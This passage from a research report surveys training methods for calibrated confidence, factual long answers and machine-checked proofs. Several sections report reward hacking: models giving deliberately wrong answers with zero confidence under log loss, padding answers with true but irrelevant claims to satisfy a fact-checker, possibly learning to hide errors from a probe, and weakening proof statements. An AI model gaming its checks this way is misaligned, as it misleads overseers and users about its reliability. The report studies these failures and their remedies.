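| Qwen3-8B, maths (repeat) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Trained-in confidence seems to generalize slightly better to new data, by 0.02 to 0.04. On familiar data neither approach is consistently better, and after mathematics training the added-on estimators were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These differences are too small to decide the choice alone. An added-on classifier leaves the model's answers unchanged but requires running a second model. RLCR needs only one model but makes its replies longer.

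### Does it work on other models?

RLCR has improved calibration in every replication covered here, but by very different amounts. Damani and colleagues also trained OLMo-2-7B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and reported an ECE of 0.14 on familiar data and 0.31 on new data. None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how RLCR would affect the leading commercial models.

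Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to how rarely models express low confidence before this training. Three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they were usually just as confident when wrong as when right. As with the rare answers in the previous section, the gradient for a number shrinks with its probability, so training hardly affects numbers that the model rarely gives. Even after RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easy one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower.

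To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on its own answers, with corrected confidence figures. Each figure is the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the result of that particular attempt, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 30 times out of 50, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training set has the same number of examples for each figure, so the model learns to use the whole range. With this step added, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on familiar data and from 0.31 to 0.18 on new data, and accuracy rose slightly.

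The evidence conflicts on whether RLCR makes models less accurate. Lee and Lee found losses of 0.6 to 2 percentage points on familiar questions for two Qwen models, and 7.4 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a loss and offers a theoretical reason. If a model is overconfident, and tends to be more confident when it is right, then making right answers more likely also raises its average confidence. Calibration requires lowering that confidence, so the two goals require conflicting changes to the weights. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence.

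In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, RLCR was about a point more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning and slightly more accurate than Ma and colleagues' method. Damani and colleagues proved that calibration does not reduce accuracy, but their proof concerns the best possible model, which actual training may not reach.

### When deliberate errors pay

Some proper scoring rules reward deliberate errors when they replace the Brier score in RLCR. For a reported confidence $q$, the logarithmic score, or log loss, gives a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer still earns 1 point before this penalty. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports 0.6 then scores $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average. If it instead gives an answer it knows to be wrong and reports 0, it scores 0. The deliberate error scores higher on average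 whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

A bigger reward for correctness shrinks this range but cannot eliminate it. Let $\lambda$ be the reward for a right answer. As an honest model's chance of being right rises, its expected reward changes at the rate

$$\lambda - \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The logarithm grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so for any $\lambda$ there are questions so hard that a slightly better answer earns a lower expected reward. With the Brier score, expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $\lambda - (1-2p)$, which is never negative if $\lambda$ is at least 1. But if the Brier penalty is doubled while $\lambda$ stays at 1, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than one with less than a 50% chance of being right.

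Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem in a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. When trained with log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, which is perfectly calibrated because an invalid answer is always wrong. Log loss did not cause this behavior on HotpotQA.

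Tan and colleagues showed that the collapse also occurs on realistic questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards and measured its accuracy:

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log loss only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
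| Correctness and log loss | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

DeepMath is a set of difficult maths problems, and the altered HotpotQA leaves out two random paragraphs per question. The two rewards without a correctness term destroyed accuracy on every dataset, because they didn't reward the model for being right. Adding log loss to the correctness reward did little harm on ordinary HotpotQA, where the model was right about two thirds of the time, but it destroyed accuracy on DeepMath. On the altered HotpotQA, accuracy fell most on hard questions. In some cases the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

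A developer who tested log loss only on ordinary HotpotQA would have missed the problem. Tan and colleagues fixed it by reducing the weight of log loss to about 0.19. This confines the incentive to questions the model has less than a 1 in 203 chance of answering correctly, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

### Answers from retrieved documents

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a Brier penalty to models that answer each question from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and may abstain. The model does not state its confidence $c$, which is calculated as the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. A right answer scores $1 - 0.5(1-c)^2$, and a wrong one scores $-1 - 0.5c^2$. A wrong answer therefore scores at most $-1$, however low the confidence.

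The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. The method starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, updates on the right and wrong attempts, and calculates the probability that the success rate is below 50%. After one right and five wrong attempts, this probability is 94% and abstaining earns 0.44 points. After five right attempts and one wrong, abstaining loses 0.44 points. If every attempt abstains, they all receive the same reward, so a model that has stopped answering gets no incentive from the reward to start again.

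Zhang and colleagues compared CalibraRL with the fixed rewards of Wei and colleagues on three datasets. For Llama 3 8B, wrong answers fell from 20.3% to 14.2% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 42.2% to 36.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 22.9% to 19.2% and right answers rose from 38.3% to 40.0%. Removing the confidence penalty lowered accuracy on answered questions by only about one percentage point, so that penalty alone accounts for little of the gain.

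CalibraRL reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 31% on average compared with the untrained models, but the error remained between 0.13 and 0.35. Documents give a model better evidence but do not ensure that its token probabilities match its accuracy.

### What a calibrated model still gets wrong

Calibration does not make answers correct. The RLCR model with an ECE of 0.03 still got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Damani and colleagues also asked their models who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. The ordinarily trained model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model hallucinated a different name, but its 25% confidence was a useful warning.

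Calibration can improve while accuracy falls. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before training it on mathematics with RLCR. On new subjects, this extra step lowered the model's ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but also lowered its accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this restored most of the lost accuracy.

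A model's confidence can also be right on average but badly wrong for some groups of questions. If a model reports 50% on everything and gets 90% of one group right and 10% of another equally large group, its overall ECE is zero, although its confidence is off by 40 points in each group. The RLCR model made errors of this kind. Its ECE was 0.30 on common-sense questions, of which it got 91% right, and 0.34 on obscure facts, of which it got 12% right. Given those accuracies, it must have been mostly underconfident on the common-sense questions and overconfident on the obscure facts.

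The ordinarily trained model looked much better on the common-sense questions, with an ECE of 0.09, but this was because its accuracy on them happened to match the 85% to 100% confidence it reported on every dataset. On obscure facts, its ECE was 0.88.

Calibration gets worse on unfamiliar questions, even after training designed to improve it. RLCR's ECE on new data was seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also sampled several competing answers to the same question. Only one could be right, so the model's confidence in them should have added up to no more than 100%. The total was roughly 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on new data.

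## Can fact-checking during training make long, open-ended answers reliable?

Fact-checking during training can make false claims in long answers rarer, but it has not made such answers reliable. In two prominent studies from 2025, about a third of the claims were still wrong or unsupported after training. An independent attempt to reproduce five such methods found almost no improvement. Long answers are harder to score than short ones because they can be partly right and no answer key lists everything they could correctly contain.

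### Turning a biography into a reward

Most of these methods follow the same steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt such as "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma".
2. Another language model splits each answer into claims that contain a single piece of information, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A checker labels each claim as supported or unsupported. It compares the claim with Wikipedia or web pages, or relies on signals from the model itself.
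4. A formula turns the labels into a score for the whole answer.
5. The score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, or it ranks the answers to produce pairs of better and worse ones for DPO.

The formula in step 4 matters a great deal. Suppose one biography makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and a safe one makes only 5, all supported. The share of supported claims favours the safe biography, by 100% to 80%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, use a formula with three parts:

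$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu B.$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an all-or-nothing reward. An answer scores 1 if the checker finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A third option is the F1 score, which averages the share of the answer's claims that are supported with the number of supported claims divided by a target, here 20.

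| Score | 16 of 20 claims supported | 5 of 5 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Meta's formula, first term only | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| With detail term, λ = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| With quality term, μ = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 |

The row for the quality term applies if only the longer biography beats the original model's answer. The last row applies if the documents contradict at least one of the four unsupported claims. If the documents don't mention any of those claims, the longer biography also scores 1.

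All-or-nothing scoring strongly favors shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being right, a biography with 5 claims has an 86% chance of being error-free, but one with 20 claims has only a 54% chance.

### Factuality tuning

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, introduced an early version of this approach with the open 7-billion-parameter models Llama-1 and Llama-2. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people, scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and used DPO to train the models to prefer the higher-scoring biography in each pair.

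In Llama-2's biographies of 59 other people, the average number of false claims fell from 5.2 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same samples to 2.0. The average number of correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. The gains were smaller for the chat version, which had already gone through post-training. Its false claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography, but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per answer on medical questions.

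A second version needed no reference texts. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a language model, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. This cut Llama-2's false claims to an average of 2.1 per biography, but correct claims also fell slightly, to 11.3. When Llama-1 answered medical questions, false claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer. Agreement among samples is an imperfect sign of truth because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

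Human raters confirmed that the Wikipedia version helped. They judged 58% of the facts in Llama-1's biographies correct before this training and 85% after it. The automatic checker reported 67% and 92%, so it overestimated accuracy but measured a similar improvement. The tuned models were also less conversational, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

### Why not just teach the model more facts?

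Fine-tuning a model on correct, expert-written texts can damage its existing knowledge if those texts contain facts it hasn't already learned, although this method looks simpler than scoring the model's own answers.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on short factual questions using Google's PaLM 2-S. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts with ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of known and unknown facts.

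The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions was 43.0% at the best stopping point, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and fell to 38.8% after it had learned them all. Accuracy fell much further when the training set contained only unknown facts. On facts that the original model had known reliably, it dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

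Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". This reduced wrong answers from 57% of test questions to about 22%, but it also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%.

Their study covered only short answers from one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in three open models. In the smallest, accuracy on reliably known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

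The two papers explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. They noted that training on unknown locations, for example, also led to errors about who founded an organisation. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between similar names. They taught a model the countries of invented cities, some with realistic names like "Bergadena" and others with random codes. After training on a million such facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes.

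A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases, so this is strong evidence for interference. Interference does not explain as easily why errors spread to other kinds of question. One possible reason is that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, a finding cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

Kaplan and colleagues found two remedies. One adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of an earlier snapshot. This reduced the loss of old facts to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. The other trains only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This also protected old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

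Scoring a model's own answers largely avoids the problem, because it mostly changes how often the model generates claims it could already generate. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this idea by rewarding answers that cover a checklist of verified facts already found in the original model's output.

### Checking new answers throughout training

Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers before training, while Meta's researchers scored new answers as the model produced them, so the training could respond to new kinds of error. They used VeriScore, an existing tool that extracts verifiable claims and looks for support in web search results, and cut the checking time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds.

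They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 prompts, then trained it on about 4,000 others, testing several versions of the reward. The results below are averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
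| Supported share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The judge ranked the version with the highest factual score last. That version had learned to add true but general statements that did little to answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The quality term mostly fixed this, and the researchers chose the version trained with it as their main model. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the original and 23% more supported ones. However, the researchers did no human validation, and they used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final scores.

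Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that partial credit is what invites such tricks. Their checker, a 32-billion-parameter model, reads the whole answer alongside passages from stored web pages and looks for contradictions. They trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards and measured the share of false claims in long answers, along with the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers for overall quality:

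| Training | False claims | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore rankings | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| General quality judge as reward | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward shortened biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly by removing false claims. These fell by about 16 per biography, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's average score on ten tests of other abilities, including mathematics and coding, rose slightly from 61.6 to 62.2.

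This balance depends on the KL penalty. In one experiment with a weaker penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. The researchers stopped training if the score on any ability test fell by more than 10%, so the good scores on those tests are partly a result of this rule.

Other researchers have varied what the checker examines. *MARCH* (2026) also penalises the whole answer for a single mismatch, but first splits the answer into claims. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of the model's reasoning as well as the final answer.

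### Reading the model's internal signals

Searching the web to check every claim is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced these searches with probes during reinforcement learning. Probes are small classifiers that read the network's internal activity. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, trained the probes on labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. They applied the probes to Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model.

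One set of probes locates factual claims and estimates whether each is false. When these probes flag a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then score the retraction or correction, and that score is used in the reward. The researchers estimate that scoring 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini.

On its website, Goodfire advertises a "58% reduction in hallucinations" and says customers can build models that are "correct-by-design". The paper attributes only 10 percentage points of that reduction to the trained model. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 come from false claims that the corrections fix directly. If the original model makes 100 false claims, the trained model alone makes about 90,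 and the full system leaves about 42.

This study also comes closest to comparing training with using the same checker as a filter. The untrained model made roughly 30% fewer false claims when the probes were running and its own corrections were inserted. That reduction was about three times as large as the one from training without checking, and combining the two worked best. The other studies mostly compare training methods, so they don't show how much of the improvement a filter could have achieved.

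The probes still caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model failed to fix or properly retract 42% of those. Side effects were small. The trained model made as many claims as before, and most benchmark scores moved by no more than a point, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two points.

Rewarding a model for scoring well on a probe could teach it to hide errors from the probe. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They saw no sign of evasion but say that longer training might produce it.

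### Satisfying the checker instead of the reader

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five training methods, including Meta's, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and tested the resulting models on common benchmarks. On biographies, 35.1% of the original model's claims were supported, as measured by VeriScore, compared with 34.2% after training with Meta's method. The only meaningful improvement was that the Meta-trained model's F1 score rose by 1.7 points when irrelevant claims were removed.

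This suggests that other developers can't count on the published gains. It does not refute Meta's result, because Amatya and colleagues used a tenth of Meta's training steps, adjusted only a small set of added weights and trained each model once.

The reproduction also shows how a model can score well without becoming more useful. A method called FAITH produced the highest share of supported claims on biographies, 37.4%, but its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims each. Of the biographies written by the model trained with Meta's method, 36% contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims.

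Gaps in the sources distort the reward too. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of claims that were supported fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, more than the difference between most of the training methods. Requiring support for every claim penalises true claims that the sources omit, which makes a model less likely to mention obscure facts. Checking only for contradictions avoids this, but misses false claims when no source mentions the subject.

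Random mistakes by the checker do less harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, they shrink the training signal by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects. With 10% and 20%, the signal is 70% as strong but still favours right answers. If the mistakes instead depend on style or topic, the model can learn to exploit them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites experiments on arithmetic in which systematic mistakes sometimes only delayed learning and sometimes made it collapse. The checker's overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

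### A lower average, not a guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proven limit on errors. They all raise an average score, and the checker that produces the score is not sound in the sense defined earlier, because nobody has shown that, for every possible input, it rarely accepts false claims.

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore against two people's labels for 300 claims. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. They agreed on only 78% of the claims, so the human labels are themselves uncertain.

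If those rates applied to the biography with 20 claims, the 16 claims the checker accepted would include about 0.5 false ones on average. If the checker's mistakes were independent, about 39% of such biographies would contain at least one false claim among the 16. Of the four rejected claims, one or two would have support. Deleting the rejected claims after generation would improve the biography but still leave a substantial chance of an error. A model trained on the same labels could not learn from them about the errors they miss.

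## Can a model be trained to prove that its answers are correct?

Researchers have trained models to prove their answers in arithmetic, mathematics and software, where a program can check each proof. Unlike the fact-checkers in the previous section, such a program can be sound, meaning it accepts only valid proofs. The guarantee comes from rejecting every answer that lacks a valid proof, and training only affects how many answers pass this check.

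### A proof that a short program can check

Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if, on questions drawn from some distribution, it usually answers correctly and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. They tested the idea on computing the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both.

For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model gives this answer and adds a proof, which consists of just two numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier then does some arithmetic:

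1. 212 = 4 × 53, so 53 divides 212.
2. 159 = 3 × 53, so 53 divides 159.
3. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first two lines show that 53 is a common divisor. The third shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and so cannot be larger than 53.

A wrong answer for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 has no valid proof. If the model answers 106, the verifier finds that 106 does not divide 159. If the model answers 1, which does divide both numbers, a proof would need integers $a$ and $b$ with $212a + 159b = 1$. None exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 53. The verifier therefore has zero chance of accepting a wrong answer, whatever the model writes. Bézout's identity guarantees that the right answer always has a proof.

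Other verifiers make random checks and have a small chance of error. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives the table $C$. The verifier can pick a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If $C$ is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new random column, the chance of missing the error is at most about one in a million.

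In an interactive proof, the verifier can also ask the model questions and base its decision on the replies. In principle, such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But for each problem, someone has to define exactly what counts as a right answer, design the verifier, and prove that it is sound.

### Two ways to train the model

Amit and colleagues' main method is transcript learning. The developers collect many examples of a question, its right answer and a proof that the verifier accepted. The model then learns to predict these texts token by token, as in ordinary fine-tuning. This requires a program that can already write the proofs. For common divisors, Euclid's algorithm can do this without a language model, so the experiment serves only to test the method.

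Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning works under certain assumptions. The number of training steps that their theorem requires grows in proportion to

$$\frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is the greatest number of tokens the model sends to the verifier and $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions on which it may fail. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many steps, and so does doubling the length of the proofs. However, the theorem assumes that the model's chance of reproducing an accepted proof is a concave function of its weights, which roughly means that it has a single peak and no false summits. Neural networks don't generally have this property.

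The other method is reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model writes its own answers and proofs and is rewarded when the verifier accepts them, so it needs no worked proofs to learn from. But a model that never writes a valid proof never gets a reward, so Amit and colleagues suggest training on transcripts first. They have not proved that the reinforcement learning method reaches a high success rate.

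The experiment used a tiny model, with about 6 million parameters, trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested on 1,000 new pairs. Trained on answers alone, the model gave the right divisor for 99.8% of pairs but no proofs. After transcript learning, it was right on 98.8% of pairs and proved its answer on 60.3%.

Out of 1,000 answers, the model trained on transcripts gave about 603 right answers with a proof, 385 right answers without one and 12 wrong answers. The verifier accepted the 603 and rejected the other 397. Better training could add proofs for some of the 385, but it could not make the accepted answers more reliable, since all of them were already right.

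The most successful version learned to show its working. Take 1,001 and 357, whose greatest common divisor is 7. The proof is the pair 5 and −14, and a model that has to write it straight away must do the whole calculation before its first token. With annotated transcripts, it first writes the intermediate results:

$$\begin{aligned}
287 &= 1 \times 1001 - 2 \times 357\\
70 &= -1 \times 1001 + 3 \times 357\\
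7 &= 5 \times 1001 - 14 \times 357
\end{aligned}$$

The verifier reads only the last pair of numbers. With such annotations, the model proved 96.7% of its answers correct. Models trained on only the first few steps of each calculation could also prove some answers that needed more steps, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps in their training data.

The 96.7% applies to questions like those in the test, where small numbers were common. It might be much lower for another mix of numbers, but the verifier would still accept no wrong answers. (Earlier work by Goldwasser and others studied interactive proofs about a model's overall error rate, which is a separate problem.)

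### Proof assistants as verifiers

A proof assistant can check proofs from almost any part of mathematics, whereas a verifier for greatest common divisors handles only that problem. Lean is the best-known proof assistant. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

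In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of language models. If the model hallucinates an invalid proof, the checker will reject it and the model can try again, so an error only wastes some computing time.

The longest proofs are now far beyond what people can check by reading. Anthropic used its model Claude to write a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that it took 11 days and 13 million lines, while Andrew Wiles's original proof has 129 pages. Claude's agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them.

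In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers on it, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained code that could interfere with the check.

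They certified the statement as well as the proof. The kernel can confirm that 17 million lines prove a certain formula, but people have to confirm that the formula is the Riemann hypothesis.

### The checker's verdict as a reward

The result of Lean's proof check can also serve as a training reward. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes how models learn by trial and error to write better Lean code, and reports that companies now want to apply the technique to software. Kruszewski and colleagues used the same kind of reward in the Lean experiment described earlier.

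This reward is much harder to exploit than the factuality scores in the previous section, because a model can't earn it with a persuasive but invalid argument. But a model can cheat if it also chooses what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. The incentive is real, though Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in the matter because they work for Runtime Verification, a software verification company.

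One remedy is to have the model prove a statement it did not write. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system for translating code from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean. The system automatically derives from the original code a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy, then grades the model's translation and proof against that theorem. This works because the original code defines what the translation should do. New software has no original from which to derive a theorem, and a faithful translation preserves any faults in the original code.

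### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Machine-checked proofs are well suited to software because testers can never try every input. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most projects. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It has only about 8,700 lines of code, but experts took years to prove that the code meets its specification.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes.

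Claude turned the existing tests into formal specifications and then wrote proofs that the code met them. The proofs cover 239 test entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). For each one, they show that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition programmers wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

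Claude also found and repaired bugs, then proved the repaired versions correct. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, lists several that ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. According to the report, Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

The property is modest, though. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square would satisfy it if it never crashed. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, are compiled for one family of processors, and run in a mathematical model of Linux. Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs, and that each guarantee covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

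Google DeepMind chose a more demanding specification for Signal, a private messaging app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a team of people and AI agents proved that the compiled encryption code matches a specification of what it should do. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on the behaviour of the compiled program, and flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

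These guarantees cover the software, not the models that helped to prove it correct. Claude may still make mistakes in its next proof, but a library it has already verified stays verified and runs without Claude. Code is one of the best cases for pairing an unreliable author with a reliable checker because people may run the same verified program millions of times, whereas a reply about a refund has only one reader.

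### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof shows that an output meets its specification, so it won't catch an error in the specification itself. Suppose the shop replaces a faulty kettle 20 days after delivery, and its refund policy doesn't mention replacements. A program that counts from the first delivery will approve a reply that offers only store credit on day 35. The customer, who has had the new kettle for 15 days, will think that reply is wrong. A better proof wouldn't help, because nobody decided whether a replacement restarts the refund period.

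Sometimes the statement is wrong in a way that makes it easy to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The model had to translate the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The model's translation said that $x$ was a natural number, but the powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5. An impossible assumption implies anything, so the false claim became a valid theorem. All the specially trained translation models in that study made silent changes of this kind, and those best at translating true statements did so most.

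Other studies cited by Tolmach and Klaus suggest that the problem is common. In one, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level statements as well formed, but only 60.5% of the statements were faithful to the originals. If all the faithful statements were well formed, about a third of those Lean accepted meant something else. In another, language models wrote program specifications, some of which accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Other models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

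A model may also prove facts about its own mathematical description of some code, and if that description is wrong, the proofs may not apply to the code. Researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data in agreement on several machines. Claude essentially wrote the textbook version of the method from the original research paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

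Anthropic and DeepMind reduced this risk by working on the compiled program, but they still needed an accurate model of the processor and operating system. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating with a program whose rules people can check, or at least running the original and the description on the same inputs and comparing the results.

A verified program can also fail because of bugs that its proofs don't cover. In an experiment described in kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, Claude attacked a file-compression library whose developers had verified it in Lean. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be proved. Claude ran 16 fuzz testers overnight. According to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the library's own code, but Claude found two bugs outside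 the proofs. An attacker could use one to make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

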